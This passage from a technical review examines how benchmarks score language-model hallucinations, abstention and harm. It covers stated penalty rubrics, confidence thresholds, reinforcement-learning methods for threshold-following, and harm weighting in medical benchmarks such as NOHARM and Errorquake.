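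A single penalty for every question would stop rewarding wild guesses, but it would treat all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues remark that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, so any penalty above zero fits the ranking.

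In their proposal, the evaluator writes the scoring rule into the prompt, which makes it an open rubric, and tests the model under several penalties for errors. The model doesn't have to guess how bad an error would be, and the evaluator doesn't have to judge severity question by question. Someone who deploys the model for elevator maintenance would still have to choose a penalty for that use.

An open rubric can state the rule in two ways. One gives the penalty. The other gives partial credit for abstaining, so that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 - t turns the second into the first. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and -3. (The preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, and the *Nature* version has the correct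 figure of 3.)

Under a closed rubric, the evaluator applies a penalty that the model doesn't know about. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applies such a rubric to three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. Google's system was more accurate than OpenAI's, 96.8% to 94.8%, but it almost never abstained and gave more wrong answers. With the penalty applied, OpenAI's system scores about 0.87 per question and Google's about 0.85. The ranking deserves little weight, because the researchers work for the company that sells the third system and tested only one configuration of each product. The design measures how cautious a product is by default, but it can't show whether the product would adjust if someone told it the penalty for an error.

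### Four frontier models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against invented answers. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. They ran the test on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The open-rubric prompt stated both the threshold and the credit for abstaining, so the models didn't have to do any arithmetic.

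Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
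| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

In the first column, ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cared about that number would leave the check out. In the two columns where the prompt states the rule, the check raises every score. At L = 0, this is partly because the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the check's second step picks the better of the two answers instead of withholding both.

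The second column shows that the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. At L = 1, the check helps all four models even when they haven't been told the rule, and GPT-5 gains more from it than under the open rubric. Without the check, telling the models about the penalty of 1 under the open rubric raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two. Stating the rule at L = 0 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because the model stopped declining questions it had a chance of getting right.

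In all cases but one, these models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence, but there is another possible explanation. A well-calibrated model that applied the threshold would answer only when the expected score was positive, so it would be very unlikely to score below zero over thousands of questions. A model with a negative score may therefore have been overconfident, or it may have had reasonable confidence estimates and failed to apply the threshold to them. Better calibration would address the first problem, but even perfect calibration would not fix the second.

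### Do the decisions follow the rule?

One way to separate the two faults is to ask a model for its confidence as well as its decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They took questions from three existing tests, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They told the models in the prompt that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which ranged up to 100 across the experiments. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 99%.

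The models abstained at nearly the same rate and kept answering almost every question, and at high penalties their scores collapsed on the harder tests. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which was correct, since the penalty for an error is no evidence about whether an answer is right. The problem was how they decided whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choice to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions.

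Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold and counting it as an abstention otherwise. The table shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, and always abstaining scores zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Threshold applied afterwards |
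|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | -0.52 | -0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | -0.54 | -0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | -0.69 | -0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | -0.61 | -0.03 |

Every model scored higher with the external threshold, so their stated confidences contained information they hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. But none of the ten reached zero, the score for declining every question. On questions this hard, most of the improvement comes from answering less. The models were overconfident as well as unresponsive to the penalties. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that they answered correctly more often, nine of the ten had positive average scores across all penalties, and the external threshold raised those scores further.

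The prompt may have contributed to the flat abstention rates. It stated the penalty but not the confidence threshold for answering, so a model had to work out L/(1 + L) for itself. It also asked for "your best answer", which may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain. A second version told the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low. The results barely changed, but this version still asked for a best answer.

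*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much such wording can matter. The study covers four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, plus some larger open models for comparison. Moon asked the models short trivia questions, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues that states the threshold. In half of the conditions, the prompt also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

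| Share of questions declined (%) | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small models, without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Twelve small models, with the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B, without the line | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, without the line | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

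At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised abstention in the small models from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. The models were mostly reacting to the offer of a particular reply, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might attribute it to the strict threshold.

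Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Asking for a short reply at the same 75% threshold lowered abstention to 9%. Permitting the model to abstain, without stating a threshold, brought it to 55%.

The flat abstention rates with the line are weak evidence by themselves, because a model already declining 93% of questions has little room to decline more. The rates would also be consistent with a model following its instructions if it assigned almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, would have to do so for 483 of the 500 questions, although it got 32% of those right when it had to answer. The results without the line don't have this problem, since abstention was low and still didn't rise. The results for Qwen3-14B don't have it either, since the model declined about two thirds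 of the questions with the line and its rate moved by only 3 points.

Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. If a model declines a question when the threshold is 50%, it should not answer it when the threshold is 90%, provided its belief stays the same. The small models violated this condition on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that reading a different threshold might itself shift a model's belief, and that some of the reversals could be noise.

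In a further test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 80%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve small models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the question and posed the choice in the abstract. Some models can apparently apply the rule as arithmetic but stop doing so when a real question is present. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with the question present, yet its abstentions hardly changed with the threshold when it wasn't given a probability.

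Moon's models are much weaker than the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, and they responded differently to higher thresholds. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four final models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas the frontier models did. Model size or training may explain the difference. But even large models often seem to follow the threshold only partly. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose but followed it very poorly when it was low. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when a 10% chance of being right was enough to justify answering.

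The four models from February 2026 are the most capable in these experiments, but their developers have all since released newer ones, so the results don't show how well the newer models follow a stated penalty.

For small models, applying the threshold outside the model works better, within limits, than stating it to the model. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this beat the "I abstain" line for all twelve models. But the conversion has to suit the questions, and when Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than abstaining every time.

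### Training on stated thresholds

If models don't follow a stated threshold, a developer can try to train them to do so by putting a different threshold in each training prompt and rewarding the model with the scoring rule that matches it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and -t/(1 - t) for a wrong answer.

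Training with random thresholds failed to teach the model to adjust to the threshold in its prompt. The model learned to abstain more, but by about the same amount at every threshold. It even refused questions at a threshold of zero, where refusing can't improve the score. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the learning problem too noisy.

They then stopped telling the model the threshold. Instead, it had to state a confidence r with each answer, and its reward was the average of what it would have earned if an outside rule had applied every possible threshold to that confidence. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the scores so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one -1 and an abstention 2t - 1. The confidence r leads to an answer at every threshold below r and to an abstention at every threshold above it. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward comes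 to

2r - r² if the answer is right

-r² if the answer is wrong.

This is the proper rule from the radiology example above, derived differently. A user can apply any threshold to the stated confidence afterwards.

The training made the model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers were right. Wu and colleagues tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This rose from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5. Accuracy rose from 29% to 40%, about the same as ordinary training achieved. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68%), and its stated confidences were slightly closer to its actual success rate.

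On SimpleQA, which does not test mathematics, the same measure rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so some of the skill carried over. GPT-5 did better, at 0.84. The small model could answer only 6% of the questions correctly, so very few were worth answering at any demanding threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason why the first method failed. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

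Suppose two of four responses abstain and the other two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, -1 and -1. The average is -0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstentions +1 and the wrong answers -1. With a penalty of 9, the average is -4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which gives the same values. The division removes the size of the penalty, which was the only difference between a strict threshold and a lax one. The size can affect these values only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

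They fix this by leaving out the division. But the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, and prompts with strict thresholds outweigh the rest, so they multiply all the rewards for a prompt by a power of 1 - t. At a threshold of 90%, multiplying by 1 - t turns a reward of 1 and a penalty of 9 into 0.1 and 0.9. As with a question weight, multiplying everything by the same number does not change the threshold.

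The incentive is therefore the same for any power, but the training results differed. With a power of 0, which leaves the rewards unscaled, the model soon learned to distinguish between thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated wildly. With a power of 1 throughout, it never learned to distinguish between them. He and colleagues got both learning and stability by raising the power gradually from 0 to 1. Knowing which strategy a score favours is evidently not enough to predict how a model trained on that score will behave.

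They trained two base models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions from mathematics and Wikipedia, using thresholds up to 0.9. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it was almost equally accurate to a model trained in the ordinary way, so the two had about the same knowledge.

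An accuracy of 81% is still well short of 90%, and results varied widely between tests. On school mathematics, the smaller model met every threshold. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for the model with ordinary training and 37 for the larger model. When forced to answer, these models get fewer than one in ten of those questions right, so they would have to decline nearly all of them to meet the threshold, but they decline too few.

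He and colleagues also compared their method with training a model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards, as Wu and colleagues did. Applying the threshold afterwards gave the better overall score with the smaller model, while their own method did better with the larger one. The confidence-trained model gave its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish a threshold of 82% from one of 88%. The model trained on stated thresholds responded to steps of one percentage point on competition mathematics.

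Moon's training experiment is less encouraging. It trained OLMo 3 on fixed examples of when to answer and when to abstain, rather than with rewards, and included thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, and 31% at the stricter 50%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding one harmless sentence that asked for a reply of a few words undid the training in both versions. At a threshold of 75%, it raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 90%. Moon used a small training set and different models from He and colleagues, so this doesn't show that their method has the same weakness. But it is a good reason to test any such model with reworded prompts before trusting it with a question about doses.

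### Danger that the prompt doesn't mention

A model that followed stated penalties perfectly might still be careless when asked about a paracetamol dose, because people who ask about doses don't state a penalty for errors. To be suitably careful, the model has to recognise from the question, or from what the user says, that a wrong answer could hurt someone. Following a stated penalty doesn't require this. Kalai, Wang, Moon, Wu, He and their colleagues all varied a number in the prompt or in an outside rule, and asked about trivia, science or mathematics, where the answers put nobody at risk.

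Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect real use, because users rarely specify a threshold. They write that a closed rubric with penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model can judge the severity of an error. They don't build such a test, and they warn that comparing different harms is difficult.

Comparing how often a model declines medical and film questions would not show whether it adjusts to the stakes. It may be less accurate on medical questions, in which case it should decline more of them even if the penalties are equal. It may also have learned to be evasive whenever a question mentions a drug, much as Moon's models reacted to the words "I abstain" and not to the threshold.

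A fairer test would keep the question the same and vary the situation. One user asks for the daily limit of paracetamol for a pub quiz, and another asks because she has already taken six grams today. The model's confidence in its answer should be the same in both cases, say 85%. If the evaluator sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 for the quiz and 9 for the patient, the confidence thresholds for answering are 50% and 90%, so the model should answer the first user and refer the second to a pharmacist or a poison centre. A third prompt could use alarming words where nothing is at stake, such as a question from a novelist whose character takes an overdose. If the model also declined to answer this prompt, it would be reacting to the wording rather than the stakes.

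Such a test should also record the model's stated confidence, because "hedging" can mean either declining to answer or reporting lower confidence. The stakes should affect only whether the model answers. A model that is 85% sure can allow for the stakes by declining to answer the patient, but if it reports being only 50% sure, it misstates its belief, even if doing so seems cautious.

The pair of prompts keeps the model's knowledge fixed, but scoring the pair requires a judgment that open rubrics avoid. Someone has to decide that an error harms the patient nine times as much as the quiz player, rather than three times or ninety. Scoring an abstention as zero also ignores the harm that declining to answer can do to the patient.

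## How benchmarks put a number on harm

Benchmarks score harm in different ways. Some use expert ratings of each possible error. Others search the reply for risky phrases, sort the questions into broad tiers, or use another language model to rate how serious the error is. Some of the resulting scores don't measure injury, and some don't depend on whether the reply was true.

### Ratings by physicians

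Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 100 real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They changed details to protect the patients. Eight language models then suggested things a doctor might do in each case, sensible or not, and a physician used language models to help merge the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. For each action, three physicians from a panel of 29 gave a rating from 1 to 9.

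The model under test writes a free-text plan for the case, and other models compare it with the list of rated actions. Leaving out an action that the physicians rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one that they rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from 5.

| Rating | The action | Severity of the error | Weight |
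|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | should be in the plan | severe | 24 |
| 8 | should be in the plan | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | should be in the plan | mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | could go either way | none | 1/3 |
| 3 | should not be in the plan | mild | 1 |
| 2 | should not be in the plan | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | should not be in the plan | severe | 24 |

The plan for a simple urinary infection, for example, should include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, but not opioids or a referral to the emergency room.

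The main score is the harmonic mean of weighted precision and weighted recall. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions with a total weight of 44. Omitting one of them would be a severe error, omitting either of two others would be a moderate error, and omitting any of the remaining four would be a mild error. A model that omits only the first action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, and a model that recommends only that action has a recall of 55%. Without weights, the figures would be 86% and 14%.

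A single physician can reverse that order, because an error counts as severe only if all three physicians give it the most severe rating. If one had rated the crucial action 8 instead of 9, its weight would have dropped from 24 to 8, and the two recalls would have been 71% and 29%.

The published agreement figures don't rule out such differences. Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as agreement if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they stand for weights of 1, 8 and 24. For 84%, the ratings were identical or one physician differed slightly, but even a slight difference, such as two ratings of 8 and one of 9, can separate moderate from severe harm. The physicians largely agreed on what a doctor should do, but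 it is less clear how far they agreed on the harm of not doing it.

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models hardly changed under neighbouring sets. The physicians didn't set these weights either. Choosing weights for stability is sensible, but it gives no evidence that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one.

The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error, which doesn't depend on the harm weights, ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before replying. These figures describe what might happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly and did nothing else, not rates of injury in real care.

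HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, also relies on physicians, but they write criteria for whole replies rather than rating actions. A reply gains points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for meeting undesirable ones. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. Adding up points can hide a dangerous error. A reply that earns 20 points for useful advice and loses 8 for a dangerous dose scores 12, the same as a harmless reply that leaves out some of the useful advice.

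### Risky phrases

Expert ratings take a lot of time, and Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, replaces them with a search for phrases. The phrases belong to six categories: instructions about treatment, warnings against a drug or action, doses, advice about how urgently to seek care, mentions of high-risk drugs, and overconfident assertions. Doshi gave each phrase a weight by hand. Telling a patient not to seek care, for example, weighs more than telling one to seek it urgently. The Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score of a reply x is then

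RSHS(x) = (sum of the weights of the risky phrases in x) / (1 + log(1 + |x|)),

where |x| is the length of the reply in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The denominator keeps long replies from scoring high merely because they contain more text, but it grows slowly. With natural logarithms, a single phrase of weight 1 gives a score of 0.21 in a reply of 40 tokens and 0.16 in a reply of 200.

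The formula does not account for whether the reply is correct. One test question comes from a patient who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for several hours and asks whether to wait it out at home. "Go to the emergency room" is good advice, but it raises the score, while "I don't know" leaves the score at zero. Doshi acknowledges that a higher score indicates only more risk-bearing language.

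This makes differences between models' scores hard to interpret. FLAN-T5-large, the largest of three older Google models in the test, gave advice about urgency in 33.5% of its replies, compared with 0.5% for the smallest. The questions included chest tightness and a severe headache with blurred vision, so some of that advice was probably right. The large model's higher risk score could reflect better advice as well as worse.

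A follow-up, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), replaced the phrase weights with ratings from three language models, which scored each category from 0 to 5 by the harm a patient could suffer by acting on the reply. The overall score is the highest rating in any category, so good advice elsewhere in the reply can't cancel out a dangerous instruction the way it can when points are added up.

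The new scale treats a missed emergency as worse than a false alarm. Reassuring someone with signs of a stroke gets a 5, and sending someone with a mild symptom to hospital gets a 3. Even appropriate urgent advice about a moderately worrying symptom gets a 2. "See your doctor", with no indication of when, doesn't count as advice about urgency and gets a 0 in that category, so a model can lower its score by being vague.

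Doshi compared these scores with a measure of hallucination on 300 replies from six small models, found almost no correlation (-0.065), and concluded that risk and factual accuracy are independent. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the hallucination rate counted missing statements rather than false ones. Physicians had listed the statements that a good answer to each question must contain, and the rate was the share of those statements that the reply failed to support. A reply of "I don't know" would score 100%. It remains unclear whether a model's false claims are riskier than its true ones.

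### Tiers for types of question

Weighting each type of question takes less work than weighting each error or phrase. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review if it trusted only the most confident ones. They tested five models that read both images and text, with several methods of estimating each model's confidence.

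Most of their results count all errors equally. To see how much this mattered, they sorted 41 types of question into three tiers of harm, with judging image quality in a low tier, for example, and diagnosing a disease in the highest. They then compared the results under three sets of weights: equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 1, 3 and 9.

The harm-weighted yield is the largest share of the weighted workload that the hospital could accept, taking the most confident answers first, without the weighted error rate among accepted answers exceeding a limit. The table gives percentage yields at a 20% limit on SLAKE, a set of 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images.

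| Source of the confidence estimate | Equal weights | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR, a classifier trained on the model's internal states | 34.6 | 24.6 | 19.9 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 29.5 | 20.9 | 16.3 |
| Average log-probability of the words in the answer | 25.1 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| InternalInspector, another trained classifier | 23.8 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Average uncertainty about each word in the answer | 22.2 | 15.2 | 11.8 |

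The ranking barely changes, apart from InternalInspector moving up one place, but the yields fall by roughly half under the steepest weights. A hospital could ignore the weights when choosing a method, but it would need them to estimate how much review work the method would save.

The yields fall because the models did worst on the high-harm questions. On SLAKE, they answered 79% of the low-harm questions correctly and 43% of the high-harm ones. High-harm questions are 15% of the set, but with weights of 1, 3 and 9 for the three harm tiers, they make up 38% of the total weight. Harm weighting can also raise yields. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy rose from 38% in the lowest harm tier to 50% in the highest, and weighting raised BICR's yield from 4.5% to 7.7%.

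These are question weights, so accepting answers in order of honest confidence is still best.

The tiers are rough. A language model drafted them and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinical expert did. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the weights illustrative and use them only as a sensitivity check. They also chose each cut-off using the same answers they scored, so the yields are upper limits.

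### Severity scales applied by models

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) has language models rate how serious each error is on a scale from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.5. Wang tested 21 open models on the benchmark, Errorquake-10k, which has 10,000 questions written by a language model. The questions cover eight fields, including law, biology and finance.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A detail is wrong, but the answer is essentially right |
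| 2 | A typical reader would rely on the wrong claim, such as the wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | The whole answer rests on a wrong central claim |
| 4 | Much of the answer is invented, such as a book that doesn't exist, with no sign of doubt |

The scale measures how misleading an answer is, not how much it could injure someone. The wrong release year for *Vertigo* and the paracetamol overdose would both score around 2 or 3, while an invented novel would score 4. An evaluator who used these scores as harm weights would penalize the novel more than the overdose.

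Wang summarizes the scores with a formula from seismology. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a - sm.

With a slope s of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A lower slope means that severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. In Wang's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but DeepSeek had a slope of 0.66 and Ministral had a slope of 1.12. By this measure, DeepSeek's errors are more dangerous. Wang also reports how many errors of each severity to expect per million questions.

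| Severity at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at most of these levels and about the same number at 3.0. The counts behind the last two rows are very small, with about 17 answers for each model at 3.0 and two compared with three at 3.5. Part of the explanation is that Wang starts the slope fit at a different severity for each model, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral in the full results, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. Someone choosing between the models would learn more from the counts than from the slopes.

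The ratings are also less reliable than those of human experts. Two judge models scored each answer, and a third settled large disagreements. Wang measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because the answers differ and close to 0 when they differ mainly because the raters do. The correlation was 0.545 for the average of two judge models and 0.85 for the average of three human experts, who rated 519 answers. Some of that gap comes from averaging three raters instead of two, but a single model also scored lower than a single human, at 0.374 compared with 0.66.

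The judge models tended to score answers too harshly. A human expert checked 340 answers that they had scored 2 and found that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. In some cases, the judges had penalized a correct answer because it included caveats. Penalizing hedging is a problem for a score meant to discourage confident errors.

In Doshi's follow-up, the three judge models agreed more on some categories than on others. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.71 for the severity of dose instructions and 0.66 for advice about urgency. It was only 0.31 for overconfident assertions, the category closest to the confident falsehoods that harm weights are supposed to penalize, and 0.19 for high-risk drugs. Doshi attributes the low agreement to the need for clinical judgment in those categories.

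Other experiments have found less agreement between judges. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which also uses a panel of models to rate the harm of medical answers, cites a study by Nasser in which alpha was about 0.04. Each judge model scored consistently, but the models hardly agreed with one another on absolute scores. Such judges might still rank answers in a similar order, but harm weighting requires the absolute scores.

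NOHARM also uses model judges, and they did much better. On 1,410 labels, they agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively). But the judges only had to decide whether a plan contained a listed action, after physicians had already rated how much harm leaving it out could do. The tasks and statistics differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems safer to have models match replies to expert ratings than produce the ratings themselves.

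### What one number leaves out

A severity rating can describe the worst possible harm or the average harm, and the two can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose one wrong answer about a drug kills one in 100,000 of the people who follow it, and another gives half of the people who follow it a day of nausea. Raters who consider the worst outcome will rate the first answer as far more severe. Those who consider the average must decide how many days of nausea are as bad as one death, and if they choose a number below 50,000, they should rate the second answer as worse.

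Doshi's scale of 0 to 5 describes possible outcomes, with "life-threatening" at the top, but raters can't record how likely those outcomes are. In NOHARM, the physicians took probability into account by judging whether an action's expected benefits outweighed its expected harm. But they recorded that judgment as a single rating from 1 to 9, so nobody can tell whether a severe rating meant a likely injury or an unlikely death.

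Harm also depends on who asks. The usual dose of ibuprofen is safe for most adults but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. NOHARM's physicians could allow for this because every case describes a particular patient. A tier assigned to a type of question can't, because it covers all patients. Errorquake's scale refers to a "typical reader", which leaves out the people an error is most likely to hurt.

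A false claim injures people only if someone acts on it, and most scales score claims as if someone will. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote plans for cases from the benchmark. When the physicians could consult GPT-5.4, they often left out appropriate recommendations that it had made. They presumably leave out some bad advice too, in which case less harm reaches patients than the text alone would suggest. Patients without medical training may filter out less. Doshi cites a case report of one who needed psychiatric hospital care for bromide poisoning after following dietary advice from ChatGPT.

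Averaging hides disagreement between raters. If three judges rate an answer 0, 0 and 5, the average is 1.7, the same as for ratings of 1, 2 and 2. In the first case, one judge thinks the answer could kill and two see no danger. Asking a fourth person would be better than using 1.7 as a weight. NOHARM's rule that only unanimous ratings count as severe avoids exaggerating the danger, but it can overrule the one physician who noticed something the other two missed.

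### Fewer questions than there seem to be

Even if every weight were right, unequal weights would make a score less precise, because a few questions would determine much of the result. Suppose a test has 90 questions with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 9. The ten heavy questions carry half of the total weight of 180. One more error on a heavy question lowers the weighted accuracy by 5 percentage points, compared with about half a point for a light question.

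The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision. If the results on different questions are independent and equally variable, it is

n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, this is 180²/(90 × 1 + 10 × 81) = 32,400/900 = 36, so the 100 questions give only as much precision as 36 equally weighted questions. For a model with an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 13, which can hide a difference between two models that equal weights would have revealed.

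The loss of precision can matter less on a larger test. The 2,094 SLAKE questions, weighted 1, 3 and 9 by tier, have an effective sample size of about 1,400. Evaluators who write their own tests can also avoid the loss by writing more of the dangerous questions. If the test above had 50 questions of each kind and each group still carried half the total weight, it would be as precise as a test with 100 equally weighted questions.

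Questions that resemble one another cause a separate loss. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they are 100 cases with ten variants each, and a model that misjudges a case tends to misjudge its variants. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. By the standard formula for such groups, the 1,100 tasks then carry about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. (Their margins of error allow for this, because they are based on cases rather than tasks.)

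Unreliable ratings reduce precision further. By Wang's approximation, 1,000 errors rated with a reliability of 0.545 give about as much information about the slope as 545 errors rated with perfect reliability.

### The harm of saying nothing

An evaluator that penalizes only false claims does not penalize "I don't know", even when the question is urgent. Most of the scores described so far work this way, including those of the radiology test RadLE 2.0 and the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose.

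Suppose a patient with chest tightness asks whether to wait at home, and the model thinks there is a 10% chance of a heart attack. A needless trip to hospital does 1 unit of harm, and staying at home with a heart attack does 50. The patient follows any clear advice, but is equally likely to go or stay if the model says "I don't know". The table compares an evaluator who penalizes the model by these amounts only for false claims with one who penalizes it for any harm to the patient.

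| Reply | Expected penalty for false claims | Expected harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an emergency, go to hospital" | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "This isn't an emergency, stay at home" | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | (0.9 + 5)/2 = 2.95 |

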